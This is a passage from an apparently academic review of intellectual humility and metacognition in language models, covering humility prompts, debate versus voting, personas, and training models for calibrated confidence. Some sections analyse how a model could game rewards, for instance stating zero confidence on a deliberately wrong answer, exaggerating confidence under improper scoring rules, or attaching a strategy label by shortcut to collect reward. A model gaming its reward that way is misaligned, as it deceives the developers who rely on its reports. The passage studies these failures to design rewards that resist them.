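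### What happened when researchers asked for humility

Sun and colleagues next added a paragraph to each agent's instructions, telling it to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, to name any conflict, and to report remaining uncertainty while still giving a final answer. On MoNaCo, GPT-5's Escalate rate rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Claude Code's rate rose from 13.9% to 60.8%, and its accuracy fell from 8.3% to 3.7%. Nemotron's rate stayed at 38.8%, while its accuracy fell from 30.2% to 11.1%.

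The rise in escalation shows that GPT-5 and Claude Code could describe a conflict when told to, but it is weaker evidence that they became better at judging when to do so. The researchers report no Escalate rate for right answers or for the control questions, so an agent that added a warning to every answer would have scored 100%. An agent with real humility would add warnings mainly where they were needed.

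The loss of accuracy is harder to explain. Telling a user about a conflict need not change the answer, and the instructions still required the agent to give one. Perhaps the agents reconsidered right answers and abandoned them, or perhaps MoNaCo's automatic marking handles qualified answers badly. The trade-off did not appear in every case. On GAIA, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 76.9%, a gain of three right answers on 13 questions. The researchers did not test whether differences between the ordinary and prompted runs were statistically significant.

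Both views can explain the result. An opponent of reduction would say that the agents had the ability but lacked the disposition to use it. A reductionist would point to a line in the added paragraph, "expressing uncertainty honestly is not a failure here", which gave the agents some information about the value of each outcome, as a stated penalty for wrong answers would. If the agents were responding to these new stakes, they may have been acting as the reductionist account describes all along, but with poor information about what users wanted.

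Other limits affect how far the results generalise. The judge, GPT-5, gave no credit for a plain "I don't know", a request to verify the answer, or a bare name or number, so Escalate misses some humble replies. In a sample weighted towards hard cases, GPT-5 matched the majority of three human annotators on 70% of Identify labels and 72% of Escalate labels. The humans agreed with one another on 76% and 85%, respectively. Two other judge models were stricter than GPT-5, so the low rates are probably not due to an unusually harsh judge.

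Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the same model in different harnesses, or different models in most of the harnesses, so they cannot say which part of an agent is responsible. The conflict and control questions also differed on the three agent benchmarks. They tested only one added paragraph, and no changes to the harness or training. They also say that their measures cover one part of humility. The measures leave out giving way under pushback, turning down tasks the agent lacks the tools for, and questions that nobody could answer with the tools available.

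### Problems without an answer key

All the agents' questions had a right answer. But "80% confident" has no obvious meaning in advice about Willa's quarrelling children, or about the woman choosing between a job abroad and her ill father. Nobody could check whether the number was accurate by counting how often such advice was right.

Reductionists could break the problem into factual questions, such as how likely the father is to need full-time care this year and whether the employer will hold the post. A calibrated model would report how uncertain its answers were. The rest would be the woman's own choice between values, and a good reasoner would tell her so. This is a sensible way to handle much of the problem, but it assumes that the model has picked the right questions, and it may give excellent probabilities for the father's health while leaving out whether he wants his daughter to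 stay.

The reductive thesis would be much stronger if training on scored questions also improved behaviour on problems that nobody can score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) is a small step toward showing this. The researchers trained models only on trivia, to make what the models said about their knowledge match what they knew. Models of every size tested then got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on school science questions that required some reasoning. But the science questions also had an answer key, so they are still very different from Willa's problem.

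In a 2025 preprint, Johnson and colleagues suggested that developers might first train a model to recognise when humility is called for and then train it to act humbly. If humility were only calibration and reasoning ability, training those well would make the second step unnecessary. They also warned that an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. This risk is greater where no answer key exists, because judges would have little besides their own impression to go on.

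### Doubting the question

Confidence always depends on a framing, meaning the set of possibilities that the model has in mind. Suppose a model faces a multiple-choice question and gives option A an 80% chance, assuming that one of the options is right. If there is also a 25% chance that all of them are wrong, the true chance that A is right is

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 75%. The model should answer if it trusts that the list includes the right option, and abstain if it takes into account the doubt about this. The newer models that abstained only a little more often when Wilcox and colleagues removed the right option may have failed to take that doubt into account.

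A reductionist would add "none of these" to the list of options. That works for a multiple-choice test, where a developer can check the results, but it is much harder when nobody has written the list. If Willa asks how her children should divide some money, a model might compare three fair ways to do it and be properly uncertain between them. The possibility that one child is bullying the other is a reason to drop the question, not a fourth way to divide the money. The model has no record of similar cases from which to estimate how often it fails to drop a question that it should.

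Hazlett (2012), in *Higher-Order Epistemic Attitudes and Intellectual Humility*, argues that it can be reasonable to believe something while suspending judgement about whether the belief is reasonable. He ties humility to these higher-order attitudes. Someone who learns that a sensible friend disagrees might keep her belief but become less sure that it is reasonable. A single confidence score cannot represent both attitudes, because a score of 60% could mean well-understood odds or a confident guess based on doubtful assumptions. A machine could keep a second estimate for its assumptions, so this is an objection more to the usual measures of calibration than to the idea that humility reduces to calibration and reasoning ability.

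Models seem to examine their assumptions less than people do. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared the written reasoning of models and people, and only two of the elements it looked for were more common in people: context awareness (a difference of 21.6%) and self-awareness (7.5%). Models' reasoning was generally denser in the other elements, especially step-by-step organisation. The comparison covers only what models write, and a model might take context into account without mentioning it.

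### What would settle the question

The cleanest test would hold confidence constant. Sun and colleagues have released all their agents' runs, so other researchers could estimate how confident each model was just before its final answer. If the models were nearly certain of the answers they got wrong and didn't flag, better calibration would be the remedy, which would support the reductive thesis. Evidence that models were often unsure but still gave unqualified answers, even after being told that users wanted to hear about doubts, would count against it.

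Developers could go further by training one copy of a model only to have accurate confidence, and another copy also to ask, defer and revise. Under the reductive thesis, the two should behave alike on new tasks if they reached the same calibration and reasoning ability and were told the same stakes. Gu and colleagues found that a model sometimes detected missing information and answered anyway, which suggests that, for now, the second copy would do better.

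Results on scored tasks might not bear on Whitcomb and colleagues' view. Testing it would require dilemmas like Willa's, including versions in which the model should question the framing and versions in which it should just give advice. Without the latter, a model could score well by doubting everything. If training on trivia and science improved the advice as much as direct training in owning limitations did, the case against reducing humility to calibration and reasoning ability would be very weak. If only the direct training helped, and calibration stayed the same, humility would be a further skill worth training.

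## Prompts and multi-agent set-ups that make models weigh several perspectives

Sun and colleagues made some of their agents report conflicts far more often by adding one paragraph to the instructions. That paragraph is a scaffold, meaning a prompt, procedure or arrangement of several models that shapes how a model reasons without changing its weights. Many scaffolds copy methods that psychologists use to make people consider another point of view. Some scaffolds only get a model to list views. Weighing those views is harder because the model must decide how much each one should change the answer, and why.

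### The methods for people

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. People tend to finish reading such evidence more convinced of what they already believed, and telling the participants to be fair and unbiased did little to prevent this. It helped much more to have them ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. Psychologists call this considering the opposite.

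In a related method for numerical estimates, people make a guess, think about why it might be wrong, guess again and average the two. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reports that in an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig, this improved judgements roughly ten times as much as simply guessing twice. The ratio is probably so large because a plain second guess helps very little.

Suppose someone guesses that a treaty signed in 1850 dates from 1820, then criticizes their own reasoning and guesses 1870. The average, 1845, is only five years off. If the second guess had been 1830, the average would have been 25 years off, which is worse than the 20-year error of the second guess alone. Averaging helps most when the two errors are in opposite directions. A second opinion that repeats the first one's mistake helps little, and many versions of this method that use AI models fail for that reason.

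In a study published in 2021, Igor Grossmann's group trained people to reflect on themselves from a distance. For a month, some participants wrote diary entries about the day's most significant experience in the third person, while others wrote in the first person. Those who wrote in the third person reasoned more wisely about conflicts with other people than they had before the training, and a week-long experiment found the same effect. Discussing a problem with someone, real or imagined, had also raised scores on the Berlin group's test.

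### Asking one model to check itself

In 2024 Wang and Zhao introduced metacognitive prompting, in which a model is instructed to work out what a text means, make a first judgement, criticise it, give a final decision with reasons and rate its confidence. Many variants followed. Liu and colleagues report that prompts of this general kind often beat a plain instruction to reason step by step, and that some metacognitive instructions contribute more than others.

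The weakness is that the same network writes both the answer and the criticism. Advani's small models, for instance, added new mistakes while correcting old ones.

Larger models don't always benefit either. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested a prompt on questions that required several linked facts. The prompt told models to identify ambiguities, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. With 500 tokens for thinking, average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions was 36.6% with the prompt and 39.0% without it. The prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 39.1% to 42.3% on one set but lowered it from 60.0% to 45.0% on the other. Perhaps considering other readings used up tokens that the models needed for the answer.

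Hills proposes a much shorter prompt. After a model answers, the user asks, "Could you be wrong?" He tested it on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, ran each example more than ten times, and found comparable results with models from three other companies.

In one example, ChatGPT had to assign each word in a list to Sara or John. It gave Sara "home" and "children" and gave John "salary" and "career". When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had used gender stereotypes. In another, it picked an answer to a medical question about the Glianorex, an organ that Griot and colleagues had invented to see whether models would admit ignorance. After the same follow-up, it pointed out that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical. The third example was about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options often fail to choose or are less happy with their choice. ChatGPT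 first presented the evidence for the effect, although a meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of virtually zero. It raised doubts only when Hills asked whether it could be wrong.

The model clearly had relevant knowledge that it had not used. But Hills did not score any answers for accuracy, and all his examples begin with a flawed answer, so they don't show how the prompt affects correct ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the follow-up leads it to correct half of its 20 mistakes. If it also changes one in eight of its right answers to wrong ones, its score stays at 80.

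Hills also suggests asking repeatedly until the model runs out of criticisms. With a moral dilemma, this eventually brought up many biases, including omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. The user still has to work out which items on the long list matter.

### Asking for confidence can weaken a right answer

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested whether models keep their correct answers under pressure. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. GPT-4o then argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns, using repetition or appeals to logic, credibility or emotion. After each turn the researchers asked the question again separately, because a model can reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer.

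In a second version, the models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5. Average resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, even though people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. GPT-4o-mini's resistance score fell by 18.7 percentage points on average. With no extra persuasion tactics, Qwen 2.5-7B's score on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%.

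Two small models often improved, and Mistral 7B gained 36.3 points on general facts with no extra tactics. Some of these gains may come from the scoring. The score counts only changes from right to wrong as failures, so a question that a model got wrong from the start counts as successful resistance. If asking for confidence made a model's first answers less accurate, its score would rise.

Huang and colleagues suggest that stating its confidence may expose doubts that would otherwise have no effect on a model, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to hold a position. A model's stated confidence usually declined over several turns before it changed its answer, so a developer could use the decline as a warning. Liu and colleagues think other metacognitive prompts might work better, since stated confidence is unreliable. The study included no frontier models.

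Simply telling the model to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments worked much better, raising GPT-4o-mini's average score from 60.1% to 95.0%. But all the arguments in the test supported the wrong answer, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored 100%. The test could not measure whether a model gives way to good arguments, which intellectual humility also requires.

### Debate and the case for voting

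In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the most common answer is used as the final answer.

Debate combines a conversation among copies of a model with a vote, and the vote alone can raise accuracy. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of picking the right one of two answers, and each copy's errors are independent. A majority of five copies will be right 68% of the time, and a majority of nine 73%. If all the copies make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 60%. To find out what the conversation adds, researchers have to compare debate with a vote over independent answers, not just with a single answer.

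Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting on seven tests, using five copies of a model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% in the best debate set-up and 76.9% with a vote. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote used only the copies' first answers, so it also needed much less computation. The size of Qwen's gap between debate and voting is a little misleading because it comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and that debate set-up 76%. On the other six tests the two were level, at about 73%.

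Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in which each copy's belief is like a bag of balls, with one colour for each answer. A copy with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then reads all five copies' answers, including its own, and adds a ball for each. If three are right, six of its ten balls are now for the right answer, so its chance stays at 60%. If four are right, the chance rises to 70%, and if two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it stays at 60%. This makes it a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value.

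Debate can even make the final vote slightly less accurate. All five copies have read the same answers, so a bad round misleads them all. In this example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% of the time after one round.

The model's copies count one another's answers but ignore the reasons for them, which are supposed to make debate work, so a good argument has no more effect than a bad one. Real copies do respond to reasons to some extent. If average accuracy never changed, answers would go from wrong to right as often as from right to wrong. But Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found changes from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%.

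Voting still did about as well. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small and medium-sized open models. They compared three copies debating for three rounds, which makes nine answers, with a vote over nine independent answers. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
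| School mathematics problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

The only statistically significant difference between debate and voting was on common sense, where voting did better. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each copy had to read what the others had written. In a separate test with teams of different models, nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

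The researchers also found a fault that could make debate look worse than it is. Some transcripts filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The copies then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before they fixed this and by 0.06 afterwards.

Other comparisons mostly found similar results. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate and voting differed by at most 0.67 points across six matched token budgets, less than the margin of error. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, because many of its wins and losses cancel out. A system that could choose the better method for each question would therefore do well, but low-compute signals from the initial votes did not identify the questions where debate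 would help.

Tran and Kiela compared debate with a single model that had the same total number of thinking tokens. At 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. Debate did better at 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning. Debate also beat the single model by 6 points on one set of questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's token limits are unreliable and can make set-ups that call the model several times look better than they are.

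They argue on theoretical grounds that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material its writer drew on, so a single model that has all the material and uses it well loses nothing by skipping the messages. In real life, this condition often isn't met. Daphne's junior colleague was worth calling because he knew the patient's history and she did not. Ferreira and colleagues note that debate worked best in earlier research when one side had information that the other lacked. Copies of one model with the same prompt have much less information to exchange.

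### Copies that agree too easily

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of a small model. In the worst case, the copies adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. Conformity was already high when each copy saw only two others. Debate was no more accurate than having each copy revise its own answer alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

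The groups also discarded right answers. In the worst case, the share of problems on which at least one copy had the right answer was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share on which the group chose it. This gap suggests that the groups failed to weigh answers they already had, though some of it may be luck, since ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 94% of the time.

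Copies of a model are especially likely to share a mistake when it comes from the prompt. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, told models that most people favoured the wrong answer. On questions about central bank policy, GPT-4o scored 87% with this misleading prompt, 72% after a debate and 94% when the prompt also warned it about bias. On medical questions the scores were 63%, 33% and 90%. On the policy questions, debate made little difference for one of the other models, and it never beat the prompt alone for any model.

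Lyu and colleagues' own method has the model find the biased sentence, name the bias and rewrite the prompt. It scored 93% on the policy questions and 91% on the medical ones. But the majority in this test was always wrong. Elsewhere, the fact that most doctors favour a treatment is usually good evidence for it, and a model that removed a sentence saying so would lose evidence it should have weighed.

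### Simulated experts and stakeholders

One remedy is to give the copies different roles, such as doctor and lawyer. A developer can also ask a single model to write what each person affected by a decision would say. These assigned characters are called personas.

Ferreira and colleagues wrote 100 personas, from a "meticulous analyst" to a "Zen master communicating in koans". For each model, they chose teams ranging from near-copies to the most varied characters available. Compared with debate without personas, every kind of team lowered accuracy on average. Teams of three near-identical personas lowered it by 4.3 points on school mathematics and 7.3 on common sense, while the most varied teams usually lowered it less.

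Their explanation is that similar personas share a bias that voting cannot remove, while varied ones at least make different mistakes. That sounds right in principle, but it fits awkwardly with their finding that more varied personas did not make the copies disagree more in the first round.

The loss was smaller in more capable models. In the largest one, Llama 4 Scout, varied persona teams beat voting by 4 points on academic questions and 2 on common sense. Relevant expertise may help too. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a medical team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% with debate, compared with 82.4% with a vote. On mathematics, a team with a lawyer and an economist did worse in every debate set-up than in a simple vote.

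Teams of different models are more promising, because their different training gives them different weaknesses. In 19 cases, teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least 10 points on knowledge questions. Even in these teams, voting corrected more errors than debate did. Voting's lead grew when more accurate models were given more weight, which is a simple form of weighing. This requires a record of each model's accuracy, which rarely exists for advice on matters such as family quarrels.

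Personas can also be stereotypes. The model that linked Sara with children and John with salary might well draw on the same associations if a user asked it to speak for a working mother. None of these experiments compared a simulated stakeholder with a real one, so they don't show how accurate the simulations are, and it is better to ask the real person when they are available.

### Voices inside one chain of thought

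Reasoning models may already simulate a discussion without being told to. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to count signs of conversation. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask itself questions and answer them, 21.3 points more likely to change perspective, and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views.

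Gemini identified five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker. The ordinary model's reasoning on the same problem contained no internal disagreement, and its answer was wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversation matters by altering a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. While the model combined numbers to reach a target, they strengthened an internal feature that becomes active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Strengthening random conversational features helped more than strengthening random non-conversational features, but only by about 4 points.

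This is good evidence that something in the conversational style helps, but the voices may not be the cause, because the same change also made the model check its results against the target much more often. In a statistical breakdown, the checking habits the researchers had counted explained less than half of the gain, and the breakdown can't show what caused the rest.

Counting the voices in a chain of thought poses a similar difficulty. Gemini estimated the number of speakers well in transcripts of real debates with the names removed, which shows that it can tell speakers apart when there are several. But this doesn't establish that a chain of thought contains several voices, because someone working alone also writes "wait, that can't be right".

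When Kim and colleagues trained a small model on number puzzles and rewarded it mainly for right answers, it began to question itself and to set approaches against each other, but it reconciled them hardly any more often than before. A number puzzle gives it little need to, since it can try one approach after another until the result matches the target. Most dilemmas have no such target for deciding between approaches.

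### Listing and weighing in one dilemma

To illustrate the difference, suppose Willa has £60,000 from her late mother to divide between her two children. Her son wants equal shares, but her daughter, who looked after her grandmother for three years, wants a larger share.

If Willa describes this and asks what to do, a model might advise her to split the money equally and talk to both children. If she also asks for everyone's point of view, it might add that her son values equal treatment, that her daughter wants recognition, that her mother would have wanted peace, and that a solicitor would want to see the will. It could then give the same advice, unaffected by the four views it listed.

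A weighing prompt would tell the model to name the fact each view depends on, ask for that fact or state an assumption about it, and say what would change its advice. The model might reply that the daughter's claim depends largely on what the care cost her. If she gave up £8,000 a year in wages for three years, Willa could first repay her £24,000 and then split the remaining £36,000 equally, giving the daughter £42,000 in total and the son £18,000. If she lived rent-free and saved about as much as she lost, equal shares would look fairer. A good reply would also admit that this calculation leaves out what the three years meant to the daughter.

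Weighing also protects against false balance, the practice of giving views equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether to stock fewer kinds of jam because too much choice puts customers off. A reply that gave equal space to believers and sceptics would be better than ChatGPT's first answer to Hills, but it would still be misleading. An average effect near zero across 50 experiments should count for more than a few famous results, so the worry about too much choice gives the shopkeeper little reason to stock fewer kinds.

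Researchers could test whether a model weighs views or only lists them by changing a fact on which one of the views depends. If the model gives Willa the same advice whether or not her daughter lived rent-free, it has probably only listed them. A vote across several runs would not reveal this, because it shows only which advice the model gives most often. If seven of nine runs recommend equal shares, the two that included questions about lost wages may still have been the most useful.

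## Training metacognition into models

A scaffold does not change a model's weights, so the model checks itself or weighs perspectives only when someone tells it to. Training could make these habits permanent if developers can find something to reward. So far they have mostly rewarded accurate confidence, because they can check it against an answer key.

### Why rewarding good decisions may not be enough

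Johnson and colleagues doubt that ordinary training can produce wise control, because the training loss measures only how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones.

Suppose developers collect a thousand of Daphne's cases and reward a model for deciding as she did. If she mostly consulted colleagues about patients with long medical records, the model could learn to recommend a consultation whenever the record is long. It would score well on similar cases but fail to recommend a consultation for a patient with baffling symptoms and a short record. Johnson and colleagues accept that rewarding outputs may indirectly favour sound strategies, but they worry that nobody can easily look inside a model to see which strategy it has learned.

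They suggest two remedies. Developers could first train a model to choose the right strategy for a case, such as recognising when to be humble, and then train it to carry out that strategy. Alternatively, developers could have the model state its strategy along with its answer, and reward it only when both are right.

Training models to choose a strategy first has worked where the choice is easy to check. Gu and colleagues trained models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and the models abstained nearly every time they detected a gap. But for a family quarrel, a person would have to label the right strategy, and a model could learn the labeller's habits. It might pick "epistemic deference" whenever a case mentions a doctor. In the second stage, the model could learn to write a humble paragraph and then give the advice it would have given anyway.

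If a model is rewarded only when both its answer and its named strategy are right, lucky answers are rewarded less often. A model that gets 80% of answers right by a shortcut and names one of the six strategies at random would get the reward about 13% of the time. But it could soon learn which strategy usually goes with which answer. If every case that ends in "call the colleague" has the label "epistemic deference", the model can find the answer by its shortcut, add the label and get the reward 80% of the time.

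Developers could make this harder with cases in which Daphne makes the same call for different reasons, such as to get a missing test result or to hear another view of what the patient wants. Even then, a model could work out the strategy and the answer independently. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations often don't match the reasoning behind their answers. Developers could check for this by replacing the model's stated strategy with a different one before it answers. If the answer stays the same, the stated strategy probably had little effect on it. Johnson and colleagues report no test of either remedy.

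### Whether a next-word predictor can regulate itself

Johnson and colleagues raise the possibility that no amount of training would give language models metacognition, just as no amount of exposure to language gets a squirrel to talk. Metacognition needs information to flow both ways between the object level and the meta level. But to choose each word, a language model passes the text so far through many layers of computation, and later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones. The model also has no explicit plan beyond the next word. Johnson and colleagues do acknowledge that models show some planning, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

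Reasoning models partly answer this objection. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so a conclusion from the last layers at one step can reach the first layers at the following step. A model that writes "that can't be right" may change its approach because of it.

The evidence that this loop carries accurate information is mixed. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 could not estimate the length of its own reasoning, yet smaller models trained on its output kept reliable internal estimates of their progress through theirs. Other work in the survey found that reflective passages often barely changed a model's confidence. The squirrel comparison therefore seems to understate what the architecture allows, but a model with a feedback loop may still not use it well.

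Johnson and colleagues also list some speculative changes to the design of AI systems. One is a checkpoint that pauses the model when its confidence falls below a threshold, so that it tries again or seeks outside verification. Others include a controller network that chooses between specialised modules, a reliability score for each source that drops when the source leads to errors, and idle periods in which a model replays earlier work and updates its calibration. Researchers have already built some related systems, such as MIRROR, which separates a "thinker" that writes an inner monologue from a "talker" that uses it in conversation.

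Many of these parts depend on a good internal signal. For example, a checkpoint triggered by low confidence will not stop a model from giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

The most direct way to improve the signal is to train on it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small open models to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and without writing out any reasoning. Training minimised this loss:

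Loss = √[average of (c − a)²]

Here c is the accuracy a model predicts for itself on a question, and a is the probability it assigns to the correct option.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the researchers had held back. The second figure came from a probe, a simple formula that computes the prediction from the network's internal activity, so part of the gain may come from no longer relying on the model's words. Training also left the modified networks unable to answer questions. Each could only predict how well its unmodified original would perform, so it provided monitoring without control.

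Yax and colleagues then investigated what the trained confidence was tracking. They compared accuracy with output consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong:

Consistency = 1 − H / log(M)

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

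On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, although it reliably picked the wrong option on many questions. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), but the test questions closely resembled those in training. When models trained on arithmetic faced questions about science or medicine, their confidence again tracked consistency. Across all the tests, the further a question was from the training data, the more confidence resembled consistency.

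The researchers suggest that the models learned to read their own state, which works for any subject and appeared early in training. They also learned their track record on familiar questions, much as an outside observer might. A model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so it cannot detect a confident error by reading its own state. Consistency sampling has the same weakness. A larger model that could reason at length or look things up would have other ways to catch the error, but this experiment did not test any.

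### Knowing how good one is and knowing where one is weak

A student can correctly predict a score of 70% on an exam without knowing which topics will go badly. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether the same is true of models that answer questions about images. Before a model answered any questions, they described a type of task, such as counting objects or reading text, showed the model two examples, and asked how many of 100 new questions it would get right.

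Most open models overestimated their accuracy, predicting 84% on average and reaching 72%. Some of the strongest commercial models underestimated theirs, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which predicted 18 points below its actual accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for searching high-resolution images, which was one of its best subjects, at 94%.

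Kim and Moon then trained three open models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of tasks not used in training. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points on average. Afterwards, their average predictions were within about 2 points of their actual accuracy.

Their knowledge of particular weaknesses improved much less. When asked which of two new kinds of task they would do better on, the trained models were right 48% to 68% of the time. Predictions based on other models' average accuracy were right 94% to 96% of the time, because what is hard for one model is usually hard for all. In some pairs, though, a model did better on the kind of task that other models found harder on average, so knowing what they find hard would mislead. On those pairs, the trained models were right 39% to 63% of the time, which is around chance.

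The researchers also trained each model on a different model's accuracy scores. Each model's estimates shifted toward the other model's overall accuracy, so two models began to underestimate their own accuracy and the third began to overestimate it. But they ranked tasks about as well as models trained on their own scores. The training had evidently taught each model an overall level to aim for and some general facts about difficulty, but very little about its own abilities.

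The training still had practical value for deciding which kinds of task a model should pass to a stronger system. On a scale where random order scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the model's weaknesses scores 1, training the three models on their own results raised their average score from 0.10 to 0.59, and training them on another model's results raised it to 0.49. Ordering the tasks by other models' average accuracy worked better than either, so a developer with access to those results would do better to use them.

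Kim and Moon had models answer five questions of each kind without telling them whether they were right, and averaged the probability each model gave to its own answers. This average matched each model's particular strengths and weaknesses better than the model's advance predictions did, although the link was still modest for most models. The confidence models stated right after each answer gave little of this information. A developer might therefore learn more by letting a model try a few questions and reading its probabilities than by asking how well it expects to do.

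### Rewarding honest confidence

In the experiments above, researchers showed models the right prediction and trained them to match it. Reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, lets a model find its own way to an answer and a confidence score. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives it no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score:

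R = o − (q − o)²

Here q is the confidence the model states, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To see what this encourages, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right, and loses q² if it is wrong. The average works out as

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward. If p is 0.6, a model that states 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while one that states 100% or 20% earns 0.20. A rule that gives the highest average reward for honest confidence is called a proper scoring rule.

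Some penalties for inaccurate confidence lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between q and o, the average reward would be q × (2p − 1). At p = 0.6, reporting confidence honestly would earn 0.12 on average and claiming certainty would earn 0.20, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

A model might also game the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which would make its calibration perfect. If developers rewarded calibration alone, this would be the best strategy on any question where the model had some doubt, and Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods were open to it. Under their reward, this strategy earns nothing, while an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average. The model therefore also has a reason to choose the answer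 most likely to be right.

The size of the penalty matters too. The logarithmic scoring rule is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it were combined with the usual point for a right answer, an honest model with p at 0.6 would average about −0.07. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version avoids this problem, as do other proper rules with a suitable limit on the penalty.

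They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required several linked facts, and removed some of the passages containing those facts so that the model had reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. Expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
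|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. It also reversed the damage ordinary reward training had done to calibration on other tasks. Still, an error of 0.21 is large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

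The models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, so the researchers tested whether the analysis or the reward had improved calibration. The reward had a much larger effect. Asking the ordinarily trained model for an analysis lowered its calibration error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

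*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score in its reward, and draws on a model's stated confidence in both its reasoning and its final prediction.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

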